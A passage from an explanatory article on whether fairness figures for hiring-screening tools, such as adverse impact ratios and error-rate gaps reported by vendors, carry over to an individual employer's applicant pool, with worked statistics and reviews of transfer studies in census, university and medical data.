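Bommasani and colleagues can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the applicants, because both usually changed from one position to the next. A ratio of 0.9 at one employer and 0.7 at another could mean that the second employer had a worse model, different applicants, or both. Some positions shared a model, and comparing them would help, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Their result shows how much variation a vendor's pooled figure can hide, but it is weaker evidence of how much the ratio would change if different employers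 used the same model.

The missing data on race is probably a smaller problem within each position than the overall figure of 60% suggests. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic information, and the company told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its survey. Most of the gap may therefore come from employers that didn't let pymetrics ask. If so, the tested positions have fairly complete data, but they all belong to employers that were willing to collect it, and results at other employers could be better or worse. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low.

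A single position can also pool different groups of applicants. The data covers four years and applicants from many countries, and only 16% gave the United States as their country. If one position recruited in both London and Mumbai and the pass rates differed between the two cities, Simpson's paradox could distort the ratio for that position.

The findings also come from a tool that used games, and a résumé screener's results might vary more or less from job to job. Without evidence on job performance, the researchers can't tell whether the employers could have justified the low ratios or found an equally useful model with higher ones.

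### Which records belong together

Most jobs don't attract thousands of applicants, so some pooling is hard to avoid. DCI Consulting (2014), whose audits of HireVue tools appeared in the New York data, advises employers to combine groups only if the applicants and the selection process are reasonably similar. It also warns that in a very large pool even a one-point difference in selection rates is statistically significant, so significance alone means little there.

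US courts have differed on whether to combine data. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, a case about police promotions, several results broke the four-fifths rule but came from small samples. Combining test-takers from different municipalities and years might have changed the outcome, but the judge refused to do so, questioning whether the municipalities' applicants were similar and whether some people appeared in more than one year. According to Gutman's *Third Circuit Favors Aggregation of Data in Calculation Adverse Impact*, a federal appeals court favoured combined data in *Stagi v. Amtrak* (2010). That case concerned one employer's rule that staff must spend a year in their current position before promotion to management. Pooling seems easier to defend when one organisation applies one rule to everyone than when the data come from a vendor's database of 156 employers.

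### Combining jobs without hiding the differences

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines jobs while comparing applicants only with others who applied for the same job. For the impact ratio, the formula is:

$$\text{combined ratio} = \frac{\sum_i B^{pass}_i \, W_i / N_i}{\sum_i W^{pass}_i \, B_i / N_i}$$

For each job *i*, *B* and *W* are the numbers of Black and White applicants, *N* is their total, and the superscript marks those who passed. In the two-job example, job A contributes 240 × 100/500 = 48 to the numerator and 80 × 400/500 = 64 to the denominator. Job B contributes 16 and 24. The combined ratio is 64/88, or 0.73, between the two jobs' own ratios of 0.75 and 0.67, even though Black applicants had the higher pass rate in the pooled data.

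Large jobs with many applicants from both groups get the most weight, and jobs that attracted only one group get none. A combined ratio for all of a vendor's clients will therefore mostly reflect the largest clients.

Any single number can still hide differences between jobs. Suppose job C passes 100 of 200 White applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants, and job D has the reverse results. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio across the two jobs is 1.0, which indicates parity, even though in each job one group passes at only 0.60 times the other's rate. Bommasani and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a tool recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

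The Breslow-Day test checks for this. It uses odds ratios, where a group's odds are the number who passed divided by the number who didn't. In job A the odds are 240/160 for Black applicants and 80/20 for White applicants, so the odds ratio is 1.5/4, or 0.38. The test then goes as follows:

1. Calculate a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for all the jobs. For jobs A and B it is 0.46.
2. For each job, keep the numbers of applicants and passes fixed and work out how many Black applicants would have passed if the odds ratio were exactly 0.46. The answers are 243.1 in job A and 17.1 in job B.
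3. Compare these with the actual numbers, 240 and 20. Square each difference, divide it by its variance, and add up the results:

$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(\text{actual}_i - \text{expected}_i)^2}{\text{variance}_i} = 0.63 + 0.70 = 1.33$$

4. Compare the total with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of jobs minus one. Here the p-value is 0.25, so there is no good evidence that the odds ratios differ.

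For jobs C and D the statistic is 33.3, with a p-value far below 0.001. When the test finds such a clear difference, Breslow and Day consider it more important to understand and describe the variation than to provide a summary figure. The vendor should then report the jobs separately.

University admissions data show why it helps to use both methods. In 1973, six departments at the University of California, Berkeley, together admitted about 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, an impact ratio of roughly 0.68. But women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most people. In a Penn State analysis that compares applicants within departments, the apparent disadvantage disappears, and women's odds of admission are about 1.10 times men's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.29. However, the Breslow-Day statistic is 18.8 with 5 degrees of freedom (p = 0.002),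 so 1.10 doesn't describe every department well. Most of the variation came from one department that admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants.

The test compares odds ratios, and jobs with equal odds ratios can still have different impact ratios. Of the first two jobs, job A has the better impact ratio (0.75 against 0.67) but the worse odds ratio (0.38 against 0.58). A vendor should therefore show each job's impact ratio even when the test finds no difference between jobs.

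The test can also miss a pattern because it ignores any order or grouping among the jobs. Breslow and Day suggest a more powerful version for when an analyst expects the odds ratios to be similar within groups but different between them. A vendor could use it to test whether employers differ by treating each employer's jobs as one group. A significant result would show that employers differ, but the vendor would need a separate measure of how much they differ.

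Small applicant numbers cause the most trouble for an employer checking its own jobs. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate works well even across many jobs with few applicants each, including jobs where nobody from one group passed, but the Breslow-Day test's p-values become unreliable under those conditions. The employer with 400 applicants a year and about 60 per job could calculate a sensible average across its jobs, but it couldn't reliably tell whether one of them was much worse than the rest.

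## Working out which differences between applicant pools change the result

An employer with few applicants can't measure each job's impact ratio precisely, but it can compare its applicants with the vendor's and work out whether the ratio is likely to differ. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data used to evaluate a tool and the data it is later used on. Many of these differences don't affect the ratio. An employer may have twice as many applicants as the vendor's average client, or applicants who all live in Ohio, and still get the same ratio. Other differences change the ratio in a few known ways, and the employer can usually estimate roughly how large the effect could be with simple arithmetic.

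### The cut-off

If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the impact ratio depends on only two numbers. One is the share *p* of the higher-scoring group that passes. The other is *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{1-\Phi(z_p + d)}{p}$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and *z<sub>p</sub>* is the cut-off that a share *p* of the higher-scoring group exceeds. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the results are:

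| Share of higher-scoring group passed | Share of other group passed | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 71% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) tabulates the adverse impact ratio for score differences between groups of up to 1.5 standard deviations, so an employer can estimate adverse impact before using a test. When the difference exceeds 0.5 standard deviations, an employer typically has to pass at least 90% of the higher-scoring group to stay above the four-fifths line.

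The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a vendor reports that 60% of group A and 54% of group B pass, for a ratio of 0.90. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, those rates imply a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations between the groups' average scores. An employer that plans to interview only the top 5% of group A should expect a ratio of about 0.72.

This calculation can be badly wrong if one group's scores are more spread out. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) considers two groups of equal ability, one of which the assessment measures with more noise. Suppose both groups have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 1.0 in the first and 1.2 in the second. A cut-off that passes 10% of the first group passes 14% of the second, so the ratio of the first group's selection rate to the second's is 0.70. A cut-off that passes 90% of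 the first group passes only 86% of the second, so the second group now has the lower selection rate. An employer should therefore ask for each group's average score and standard deviation as well as its selection rate.

### A different mix of applicants

Suppose a tool passes 30% of junior applicants and 70% of senior ones, whichever group they belong to. If half of each group is senior, both groups pass at 50% and the impact ratio is 1.00. At another employer, 70% of group A and 30% of group B are senior:

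$$\text{Group A: } 0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 58\%$$

$$\text{Group B: } 0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 42\%$$

The ratio is now 42/58, or 0.72. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of applicants changes but people with the same recorded features are as likely as before to do the job well.

The 16-point gap is the difference between the groups' senior shares (40 points) multiplied by the difference between senior and junior pass rates (also 40 points). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on choosing data to make models fairer, shows more generally that the gap is small if the groups have similar features or if the tool's output varies little with the features that differ between them. So an employer whose applicants are 80% senior in both groups would pass a larger share of applicants than the vendor's other clients but would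 still have a ratio of 1.00.

That reassurance holds only if the tool treats equally senior people alike. Suppose it doesn't:

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior applicants | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Senior applicants | 70% | 66.5% | 0.95 |
| Vendor's pool (80% of each group senior) | 62% | 57.4% | 0.93 |
| Employer's pool (20% of each group senior) | 38% | 30.1% | 0.79 |

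The ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.79 because the employer mostly hires at the level where the tool does worst, even though the two groups have the same mix of junior and senior applicants within each pool. This is easy to spot if the vendor reports results separately for each level, and the employer can then correct for it by reweighting those results to its own mix.

Reweighting can't help with types of applicant missing from the vendor's data. As *FairBED* points out, any fairness figure for them is an extrapolation. This would be true of career changers, for example, if the vendor's data contained none.

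### Different shares of people who would do the job well

Pools can also differ in how many applicants would succeed in the job. Researchers call this label shift if the qualified applicants in one pool otherwise look like those in the other, and the same is true of the unqualified applicants. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens if the share of qualified people changes by different amounts in different groups. A group's selection rate is:

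$$\text{selection rate} = q \times TPR + (1-q) \times FPR$$

The group's share of qualified applicants is *q*. The tool passes a share *TPR* of those people and a share *FPR* (the false positive rate) of the rest. Suppose it passes 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified applicants in every group:

| Pool | Qualified, group A | Qualified, group B | Passed, group A | Passed, group B | Impact ratio |
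| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's | 50% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |
| Employer's | 60% | 35% | 60% | 47.5% | 0.79 |

The tool's error rates are the same in both pools and both groups. A vendor's claim of equal error rates would therefore be true for this employer, but a claim of equal selection rates would not. The share of passing applicants who would do the job well also differs between the pools. It is 73% for both groups in the vendor's pool, but 80% for group A and 59% for group B at the employer.

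A more accurate tool would have a lower ratio here. If it passed 95% of qualified applicants and 5% of the others, the employer's ratio would be 0.62. A tool that picked people at random would have a ratio of 1.00 everywhere. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a tool that is better than random can't select the two groups at equal rates in both pools unless the changes in the two groups balance. If the tool distinguishes qualified from unqualified people equally well in each group, the changes balance only when the share of qualified people rises or falls by the same number of percentage points in both.

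They also show how to estimate the share of qualified people without knowing who is qualified. In the example, group B's selection rate of 47.5% implies that (47.5 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 35%, of its applicants are qualified. This inference is risky in hiring because the selection rate would also be 47.5% if half of group B's applicants were qualified and the tool passed only 65% of them. An analyst who assumed label shift would then mistake a fault in the tool for a shortage of qualified applicants.

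### Why an accurate tool can have unequal error rates

Employers could rely on error rates alone if applicant pools differed only by label shift, but error rates depend on the mix of applicants and can differ between groups even if the tool is as accurate as its information allows. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for this reason, equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness.

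Suppose that in both groups, 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones would do the job well. The tool's only information about applicants is whether they have experience, so it passes those who do and rejects the rest. Experienced applicants make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would do the job well | 56 | 38 |
| Of those, passed | 48 (86%) | 24 (63%) |
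| Would not do the job well | 44 | 62 |
| Of those, passed | 12 (27%) | 6 (10%) |

The tool rejects 14% of the good applicants in group A and 37% of those in group B. It is still calibrated, because applicants who pass have an 80% chance of success in either group. The gap in error rates would disappear at an employer where both groups had the same experience.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second comparison that holds the mix of experience constant. In the example, an analyst would reweight all the applicants so that 30% have experience, as in group B. The tool would then pass 63% of the good applicants, the same rate as for group B, so the difference in experience explains the whole gap.

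A vendor shouldn't conclude from that result that the tool is fair. A terrible tool that passed only inexperienced applicants would also look fair in this comparison, because it would treat equally experienced people alike. The original tool still rejects more than a third of group B's good applicants. The vendor might be able to reduce that share by collecting better information about people without experience.

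The explanation doesn't always work on real data either. Pfohl and colleagues used US census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps in model performance between racial groups for income than for insurance. Adding race to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group, so the recorded characteristics had left out something that helped predict coverage. An employer therefore can't assume that a gap would vanish if its applicants had the right mix of recorded characteristics.

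### A changed link between the score and the job

Two employers with identical applicants can need different things from them. A tool might give high scores to people who work quickly on their own, and those scores could predict performance well in a warehouse but badly in a care home. Researchers use the term "concept shift" for a change in the link between applicants' features and their performance.

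An employer can't detect concept shift from selection rates or the impact ratio, because these depend only on who passes. Error rates and calibration can still change a great deal, and by different amounts in different groups. For example, 70% of the people who passed in each group might have done well at earlier employers, while at this employer 70% do well in group A and 50% in group B.

Concept shift may be common in the kind of data employers keep. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes it as prevalent in tabular data (rows of recorded facts, as in an applicant database), whereas changes in the inputs dominate in image data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the difference to missing variables and hidden confounders. For instance, a vendor's database may not record how much training each employer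 gives new staff, although this could decide whether an inexperienced recruit succeeds. Neither paper is specifically about hiring, so they give an employer a reason to ask about concept shift but no estimate of its size.

If everyone in the vendor's records has a degree, nobody can use those records to find out whether the score means something different for people without one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined where two pools don't overlap, and proposes a replacement that analysts can estimate from finite samples.

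### Who gets as far as the tool

The employer's own recruiting also affects the ratio, and attracting more applicants from a group can make the result look worse for that group. Suppose the tool passes 120 of 200 applicants from group A (60%) and 54 of 100 from group B (54%), for a ratio of 0.90. The employer then advertises through a training scheme and attracts another 100 applicants from group B, of whom 30 pass. Group B's total is now 84 of 200, or 42%, and the ratio falls to 0.70, even though 30 more people from group B passed and nobody was treated worse.

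The US guidelines' exception for special recruiting could apply here. Conversely, the EEOC says that a ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact under the guidelines if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants of one race or sex. An employer that discourages all but the strongest applicants from group B could have a high ratio as a result.

An earlier screen can also make the tool look better than it is. Take the tool with a group difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and suppose an employer uses it to select the top 10% of group A. The ratio is 0.57. A second employer first removes everyone below group A's average, using a test that ranks people in the same order as the tool. That test passes 50% of group A and 38% of group B. The tool then selects the same people as at the first employer, but among the applicants who reached it, it passes 20% of group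 A and 15% of group B, for a ratio of 0.74. As long as the comparison group stays the same, the ratios at each stage multiply:

$$0.76 \times 0.74 = 0.57$$

A vendor whose clients mostly screen people beforehand will therefore tend to report better ratios than an employer without such a screen should expect.

Real screens don't rank people identically, and how closely their rankings agree affects who is hired. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models a shortlist with equal numbers of women and men, drawn from a pool with fewer women than men, followed by a hiring decision. In this model, the share of women among the people hired falls as the hiring score agrees more closely with the shortlisting score.

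For example, an employer might shortlist 100 of 200 women and 100 of 800 men. If women and men have the same distribution of scores, the shortlist contains the top half of the women and the top eighth of the men. The vendor's tool then screens the shortlist, with a cut-off that would pass 16% of the original pool. If its scores are unrelated to the earlier ones, it passes women and men at the same rate. If its scores are almost the same as the earlier ones, it passes nearly all the shortlisted men and about 32% of the shortlisted women. The women's pass rate divided by the men's could therefore be anywhere from 1.00 to 0.32, depending on how closely the tool's scores match the earlier ones.

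Filters can also make a model's predictions wrong. Pfohl and colleagues analyze the best possible model trained on people who passed a filter and then used on everyone. Its predictions remain accurate if the filter depended only on the model's input features, such as experience. If the filter depended on how well people would perform, as an employee's recommendation might, the scores no longer match people's actual chances of success. If it depended on both performance and group, the same score can correspond to different chances in different groups. A vendor whose data comes mostly from employee referrals may have this problem when it sells to an employer that recruits through open advertisements.

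### A new comparison group, setting or version

A group's impact ratio can fall even when the tool passes the same share of that group. Suppose a vendor's clients pass 60% of White, 57% of Asian and 54% of Black applicants. At one employer, the rates for White and Black applicants are the same, but 72% of Asian applicants pass. The ratio for Black applicants drops from 0.90 to 0.75 because Asian applicants now have the highest rate and become the comparison group. The employer should look at the selection rates as well as the ratio, to see whether the group's own rate changed or the comparison group's did.

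Many vendors let employers choose which parts of an assessment to use and how much weight to give them. Sackett and colleagues give the group difference for two equally weighted scores, where *r* is the correlation between them:

$$d_{combined} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r}}$$

If two uncorrelated scores each have a group difference of 0.3, the combined score has a difference of 0.42. For an employer that passes half of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio falls from 0.76 with one score to 0.67 with both. If the second score instead has no group difference, adding it reduces the difference by less than people expect, to 0.21 rather than the average of 0.15, and the impact ratio is 0.83.

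A new version of the tool can change the result even if it ranks applicants in the same order. If a cut-off of 0.5 used to pass 60% of applicants and now passes 30%, the employer is selecting more strictly without having chosen to. The result can also depend on time limits, the language of the test, how unanswered questions are treated and, if the tool uses a language model, the prompt.

### Which figures survive which changes

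For a tool that stays the same, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, list conditions under which three kinds of result carry over to a new setting. In hiring terms:

- The gap in selection rates carries over if the tool's inputs have the same distribution within each group.
- The error-rate gap carries over if the inputs have the same distribution among each group's qualified applicants, and also among its unqualified applicants.
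- The error rate for people with a given set of inputs carries over if those inputs still imply the same chance of success.

Applied to the differences above, the conditions give this table:

| What differs between the pools | Selection-rate gap and impact ratio | Error-rate gap | Error rate for people with the same inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the relative sizes of the groups | Carry over | Carries over | Carries over |
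| The mix of applicants within groups (covariate shift) | Can change | Can change | Carries over |
| The shares who would do the job well (label shift) | Can change | Carries over | Can change |
| Only the link between inputs and performance (concept shift) | Carry over | Can change | Can change |
| Several of these at once | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The last column assumes that a person's group gives no further information about performance once the inputs are known. Changing the cut-off, settings or version alters the tool itself, and in that case the table can't be relied on.

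Each measure in the table can change under at least one of the listed differences between applicant pools. A vendor that reports both impact ratios and error rates protects an employer better than one that reports either alone, but only if the pools differ in just one of these ways.

### Two medical models that did not transfer

In practice, the differences often occur together, as Schrouff and colleagues found in two medical experiments. The models in those experiments are several generations old, but the researchers had outcomes for every patient, which employers almost never have for applicants.

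Researchers trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs and patient information, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They then applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US data and 12.86 on the Colombian data.

To find out why, they compared the two sets of cases in stages. They started with age and sex, then compared how common each skin condition was among people of the same age and sex, and finally compared the images for people who also had the same condition. At each stage they reweighted the cases so that earlier differences wouldn't affect the comparison. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency, and the images differed too. None of the requirements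 for carrying over a fairness result were met.

The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay for more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in general units and tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but in the general units the model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other patients, and in the cardiac units it performed better for them. An employer that compared only the size of the gaps would miss this kind of change.

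The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4. This should worry anyone who buys a tool that the vendor has tuned to look fair on a reference group, because even honest tuning can make the results worse for a particular employer.

Schrouff and colleagues think the reason for admission, which was not among the model's inputs, explains many of the differences between the units. Their tests can't detect changes in something nobody recorded. The tests also need plenty of data, so a small employer that finds no difference between the pools hasn't shown that they match. Two experiments are too few to establish how often fairness results fail to transfer, and studies across many sites are better evidence.

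### How far the result could move

An employer that can't predict its result might still want to know the worst case. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive upper limits on the gap between groups' selection rates. For a change in the mix of applicants, the limit is:

$$\text{employer's gap} \le \text{vendor's gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{s_g(1-s_g)V_g}$$

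Here *s<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s selection rate in the vendor's pool, and *V<sub>g</sub>* measures how much the group's mix of applicants differs between the employer's pool and the vendor's. *V<sub>g</sub>* is the variance, over the vendor's applicants, of the ratio of the employer's share of each applicant's type to the vendor's share.

In the example with junior and senior applicants, half of each group was senior in the vendor's pool, but 70% of group A was senior at the employer. The ratios for group A are 70/50, or 1.4, for senior applicants and 30/50, or 0.6, for junior ones, so their variance is 0.16. Group B has the same variance. Each group adds √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16), or 20 points, so the limit is 40 points, while the actual gap was 16. The limit is higher than the actual gap because it also has to cover a tool that passes every senior applicant and no junior ones, which would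 have a gap of 40 points.

For label shift, the limit is simpler:

$$\text{employer's gap} \le \text{vendor's gap} + \sum_g B_g \, |TPR_g - FPR_g|$$

*B<sub>g</sub>* is the largest possible change in the group's share of qualified applicants. In the earlier example, the share rose by 10 points in group A and fell by 15 in group B, and the tool's pass rate was 50 points higher for qualified applicants than for unqualified ones. The limit is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 12.5 points, which equals the gap that resulted. If both shares had risen, the changes would have partly cancelled, but the formula would still have added them.

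Both formulas need a limit on how different the pools can be, because without one almost any gap is possible. Chen and colleagues assume that someone has already set this limit, but an employer rarely has it. For the mix of applicants, an employer could calculate the difference from its own applicants' features, broken down by group. But if it has those records, it can usually run the tool on them and count who passes. For label shift, it would need to know how many people in each group would do the job well, including those it never hires.

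The label-shift formula is more useful for working backwards, from a change in the result to the change in the applicant pool that would cause it. Suppose the vendor's selection rates are 60% for group A and 54% for group B, and the tool again passes qualified applicants at a rate 50 points higher than unqualified ones. If group A's rate stays at 60%, group B's would reach the four-fifths line at 48%. That 6-point fall would take a 12-point drop in group B's share of qualified applicants. The employer may not know that share, but it may have a view on whether a drop of that size is plausible.

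Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and comparing women with men. The main difference between states was in people's characteristics, while the main difference between 2014 and 2018 within the same state was in incomes. The label-shift limit had the right order of magnitude for changes over time, but the covariate-shift limit was useful for moves between states only at some cut-offs. If hiring is similar, an employer in a new region should worry most about differences in the mix of applicants, and one that relies on an old report should worry more about changes in the share who are qualified.

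If the mix and the share of qualified applicants both differ, as they did with the skin-condition model, an employer can't just add the two limits, because combining them would require information about an intermediate pool that doesn't exist.

### Facts to compare between the pools

An employer should compare the pools within each group, because the overall figures can match while the groups differ. In the example with junior and senior applicants, half of the applicants in each pool are senior if the two groups are the same size. An employer that compared only the totals would miss the fall in the ratio from 1.00 to 0.72.

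| Fact to compare | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Share of applicants the employer will pass, and each group's average score and spread | Together these allow a rough forecast of the ratio at the employer's own cut-off |
| Experience, education and job level within each group | A difference matters if the tool rewards the feature, or if it treats the groups less equally at some levels than others |
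| Types of applicant missing from the vendor's data | The vendor has no evidence about them, and reweighting can't supply it |
| Sources of applicants within each group, such as referrals, agencies and outreach campaigns | A new source can lower the ratio even while more people from the group pass |
| Screens before the tool, and anyone allowed to skip it | An earlier screen may have removed part of the disparity from the vendor's figures |
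| Duties, training and the employer's definition of good performance | Error rates from elsewhere may not apply, even if the impact ratio does |
| The group with the highest selection rate | A change here can alter every other group's ratio |
| Version, modules, weights, time limits and language | The vendor may have tested what amounts to a different tool |

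## Judging how much group results vary from place to place

Comparing applicant pools can suggest which way an employer's impact ratio might move, but not how far ratios move in practice. Ideally, a study would run one screening tool at many employers and calculate the ratio at each. Nobody seems to have published one, although the pymetrics records might make it possible, because Bommasani and colleagues counted 42 models that screened applicants at more than one company. For now, the best evidence on a single model at many sites comes from census records, universities and hospitals.

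### The same model in different places

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used US census records to train models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They trained each model on data from one state and tested it on the other 49. They measured fairness as the difference between racial groups in the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000, which corresponds to the gap in selection rates in hiring. This difference varied substantially from state to state and could be larger or smaller than in the training state, with no obvious pattern.

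Results varied much less over time than from place to place. A model trained on nationwide data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the racial gap hardly changed. An employer might therefore learn more from a four-year-old report on similar applicants than from a new report on different ones. I would not rely on this too heavily, because a country's population changes slowly, while one employer's applicant pool can change in months if the employer opens a site in a new city.

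Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, trained models at four US public universities to predict which first-year students would return the following autumn, then tested each model at all four. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher score to a student who returned than to one who did not (0.5 is no better than guessing). The fairness gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among four groups, defined by sex and underrepresented-minority status.

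| University where the model was used | Students who return | Gap, model from A | Gap, model from B | Gap, model from C | Gap, model from D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B | 57% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| C | 94% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D | 98% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Gardner and colleagues emphasise the comparison across each row. A university that borrowed a model had about the same gap as it would have had with its own, and none of the differences was statistically significant, which is good news for anyone who can't afford to build a model. But an employer reading a vendor's report needs the comparison down each column, where the same model has very different gaps at different universities. The model from university A has a gap of 0.14 there and 0.49 at university D.

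Some of that difference is probably due to chance. University B is small, and only 2% of students at university D drop out, so the estimates for both are imprecise. Chance also tends to inflate the gap between the best and worst of four groups, especially in small samples, because the gap can't be negative.

These are fairly old results from simple models, but a newer study also found large differences between sites. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided patients at five hospitals by whether they resembled the data used to develop a model. At every hospital, the model made markedly more errors on patients who didn't. These patients were a substantial share of the total at three hospitals and a small share at the other two, so the model was safer to use at some hospitals than at others. The study didn't compare demographic groups, so it supports the general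 point that results vary between sites but provides little evidence about the size of fairness gaps.

### Models adjusted to be fair

Adjusting a model for fairness can work very well on the data used to make the adjustment but fail on data from other places. In the nationwide census data, Ding and colleagues' unadjusted model predicted a high income 17.7 percentage points more often for White people than for Black people. Setting a different cut-off for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points. But when they made this kind of adjustment in one state and used the model in others, the gap often came back.

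Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, tested this more thoroughly. They trained 3,456 models on one large collection of chest X-rays, using six training methods, some designed to make models fairer. They then tested the models on X-rays from other collections. Models that were more accurate on the original collection were reliably more accurate on the others, but models that were fairer on the original collection were not reliably fairer on the others.

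The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, such as fluid around the lungs paired with age. In five of them, models that were fairer in the original setting tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness in the original setting was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.98, so a vendor that picked the model that was fairest in the original setting would have helped outside patients a great deal in some cases and harmed them in others.

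A gap between groups can appear when a model is used on new data. One model that looked for healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate on its original collection, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On another collection, the error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model using only the home data. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap worked less well than choosing one whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics. This might also be true of hiring tools, but the X-ray results aren't enough to show that. An employer can more simply ask whether the vendor chose or adjusted its model using the same data that appears in the fairness report. If it did, the reported figure is probably too optimistic,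 partly because the best of many measured results is usually partly due to luck.

### The argument that most variation is chance

Differences between sites can look large even when they are due to chance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) ranked groups of hospital patients by how much different models disagreed about them. The ranking from one part of the data had a correlation of only 0.032 with the ranking from another, so a hospital that acted on the first would have been acting mostly on noise.

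Personnel psychologists long argued about the same problem with hiring tests. A test's validity is the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. For much of the twentieth century, studies of the same test at different employers found very different validities, and many psychologists concluded that every employer needed its own study. From 1977 onwards, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation was sampling error, and that one large pooled study was a better guide than a small local one. Their position is called validity generalisation.

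Sampling error alone can make a test's results differ widely between employers. Suppose a test has a true validity of 0.25 at every employer, and each employer studies 70 of its staff. About 95% of the studies will produce a validity estimate between 0.03 and 0.47, and nearly half won't show a statistically significant correlation. An employer that got 0.05 might wrongly conclude from its small study that the test doesn't work there.

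A vendor could make the same argument about fairness and would be right about the noise. A ratio of 0.75 among 400 applicants isn't strong evidence that the vendor's 0.90 is wrong for that employer.

### What the reanalysis changed

Pooled studies also have problems. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the field's corrections for range restriction had substantially inflated its estimates of validity.

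Range restriction occurs because an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired people with high test scores, their scores cover a narrower range than applicants' scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Analysts therefore adjust the correlation upwards. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises the correlation by about 67%.

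Many studies, however, gave the test to existing employees hired in some other way, such as by interview. Their test scores are restricted only if the two methods rank people similarly. Sackett and colleagues found that correlations between different methods rarely exceed 0.50, and at that level the correction is usually below 10%. Analysts had often applied the large corrections from studies of the first kind to studies of both kinds. Without this mistake, average validities for many methods fall by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews replace cognitive ability tests at the top of the ranking.

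Critics replied that many studies of existing employees contain the information needed for a correction, and that omitting the correction makes the new estimates too low. One also objected that the reanalysis didn't account for job complexity. Sackett and colleagues don't oppose correction where the applicants' spread of scores is known, but they say it often isn't.

This dispute is mostly about how high validity is on average. Small local studies are still as noisy as Schmidt and Hunter said. But the dispute should make employers more careful about pooled figures that depend on adjustments, because an error in one widely used correction affected estimates for many selection methods. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used and taught the flawed approaches.

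### Why stable validity doesn't mean a stable impact ratio

A test's impact ratio may vary between employers even if its validity generalises perfectly, because each employer's cut-off score and recruiting can change the ratio without affecting how well the test predicts performance.

Suppose a test has a validity of 0.30 at two employers, and scores follow bell curves:

| | Validity | Difference between groups' average scores | Share of group A passed | Share of group B passed | Impact ratio |
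| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
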